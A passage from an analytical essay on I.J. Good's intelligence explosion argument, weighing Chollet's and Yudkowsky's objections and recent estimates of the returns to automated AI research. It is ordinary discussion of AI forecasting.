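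Chollet's central objection is that intelligence can't grow in isolation. A mind develops in a particular body and environment, and he doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days. He concludes that no one can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent "merely by tuning its brain". Yudkowsky replies that people have learned to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though their ancestors' environment hadn't prepared them for any of these. He argues that an AI might need some experience to learn to control a new body, but not necessarily much.

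Chollet's objection applies more to the passage than to the whole paper. In the passage, the machine looks like a mind without a body, but elsewhere Good gives it senses, limbs and a teacher, and insists that its neural net must be properly connected to its inputs and outputs. He also jokes that some whales may be ultraintelligent, since a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's. Such a whale would support Chollet's case, because it could perhaps think of a better machine but would have no hands to build it and no engineers to help.

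Chollet's other main objection applies to both the paragraph and the paper. He argues that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than itself. In his view, civilisation does this through countless people, books and computers, so a superhuman AI working alone would have no more success than one person. Good is vulnerable to this objection because he compares the machine with "any man" rather than with a team.

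Yudkowsky's best reply is that people don't combine very efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. A single mind can therefore beat a large group, but a chess game needs one consistent plan and no equipment. Building a better computer takes factories, materials and experiments, and large numbers of people are more useful for that work.

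They also disagree about what feedback does in practice. Chollet claims that self-improving systems such as science make only linear progress, because bottlenecks appear as they grow. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time despite its bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's general claim, but an economy growing by a few percent a year isn't an explosion in Good's sense. Past growth also doesn't guarantee that the same pattern will continue. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that fitted world population growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

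Yudkowsky makes a more useful concession when he imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster. He thinks progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because their computer experiments would still run at the same speed. That would still be an enormous increase, but it implies that better designers don't bring proportionately faster progress, which Good's argument doesn't allow for.

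### Attempts to measure the returns

When Good wrote, nobody could measure how much a machine contributed to designing its successor, but by 2026 people could at least try. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development at the AI company Anthropic that AI systems did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, sum up the main uncertainty in a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. It describes what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, when better AI supplies more research labour but further discoveries become harder. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the extra labour and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long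 as *r* stays there. This is the comparison between better fishers and an emptying pond, in a form that researchers can estimate.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate *r*, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

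These estimates support Good's argument, but several things could still slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion. Some tasks may resist automation. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how short a generation can be. Data may also run short in fields such as biology, where a model can't check its answers quickly. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, but that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to start one.

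The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Ho and Whitfill's article with a summary that calls the debate's data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in 2026, warns that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that much of what looked like better algorithms may have been better data. Lowering an *r* of 1.2 by only one-sixth would bring it to 1.

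Ord also points out that whether growth continues without limit depends on returns at every level of intelligence, so no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion. The table is a small example of this problem, since its two columns agree after one generation. Thorstad made a similar complaint about the Turing example, and it also applies to measurements that support the sceptics.

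These models also describe something slightly different from Good's explosion. Many of them track how efficiently AI uses its computers, and so how many artificial researchers a company can run. Ord says this is really a "labour explosion". A million copies of a competent researcher might transform science, but no single copy would far surpass every human. The newer argument therefore starts from a less capable machine than Good's, and that starting point is better supported because researchers can study such machines now. The newer argument also includes estimates and a list of possible obstacles, whereas Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

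### In defence of the excerpt

Good can reasonably be quoted briefly, because his inference doesn't rely on his subassembly theory of the brain. He separated the two himself in the Conclusions, where he hopes that the theory will contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine has no vast neural net in it. The rest of the paper wouldn't make the argument for an explosion more convincing either. Thorstad lists Good among those who have defended the singularity hypothesis, but Good's paper defends it only in the passage and the few paragraphs after it.

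People also quote founding statements for the idea they introduced, without covering everything the author believed. Thorstad and Ord both stop at "left far behind", and Ord adds an ellipsis to show that Good continued. The Princeton post quotes only the clause about designing better machines, with an ellipsis at each end. All three writers discuss the intelligence explosion, and their readers get Good's claim about it in his own words.

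Good's own restatement also gives some support to a shorter "last invention" claim. He left the proviso out of his Conclusions, so a quoter might argue that he didn't think it essential. But this would justify quoting the forecast sentence from the Conclusions, not ending a different sentence before its proviso. Anyone who quotes the forecast sentence in full must also include "more probable than not" and "within the twentieth century", which make it much less impressive.

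The defence therefore covers the definition and the intelligence explosion, but not the first half of the "last invention" sentence, which someone writing about the explosion doesn't need.
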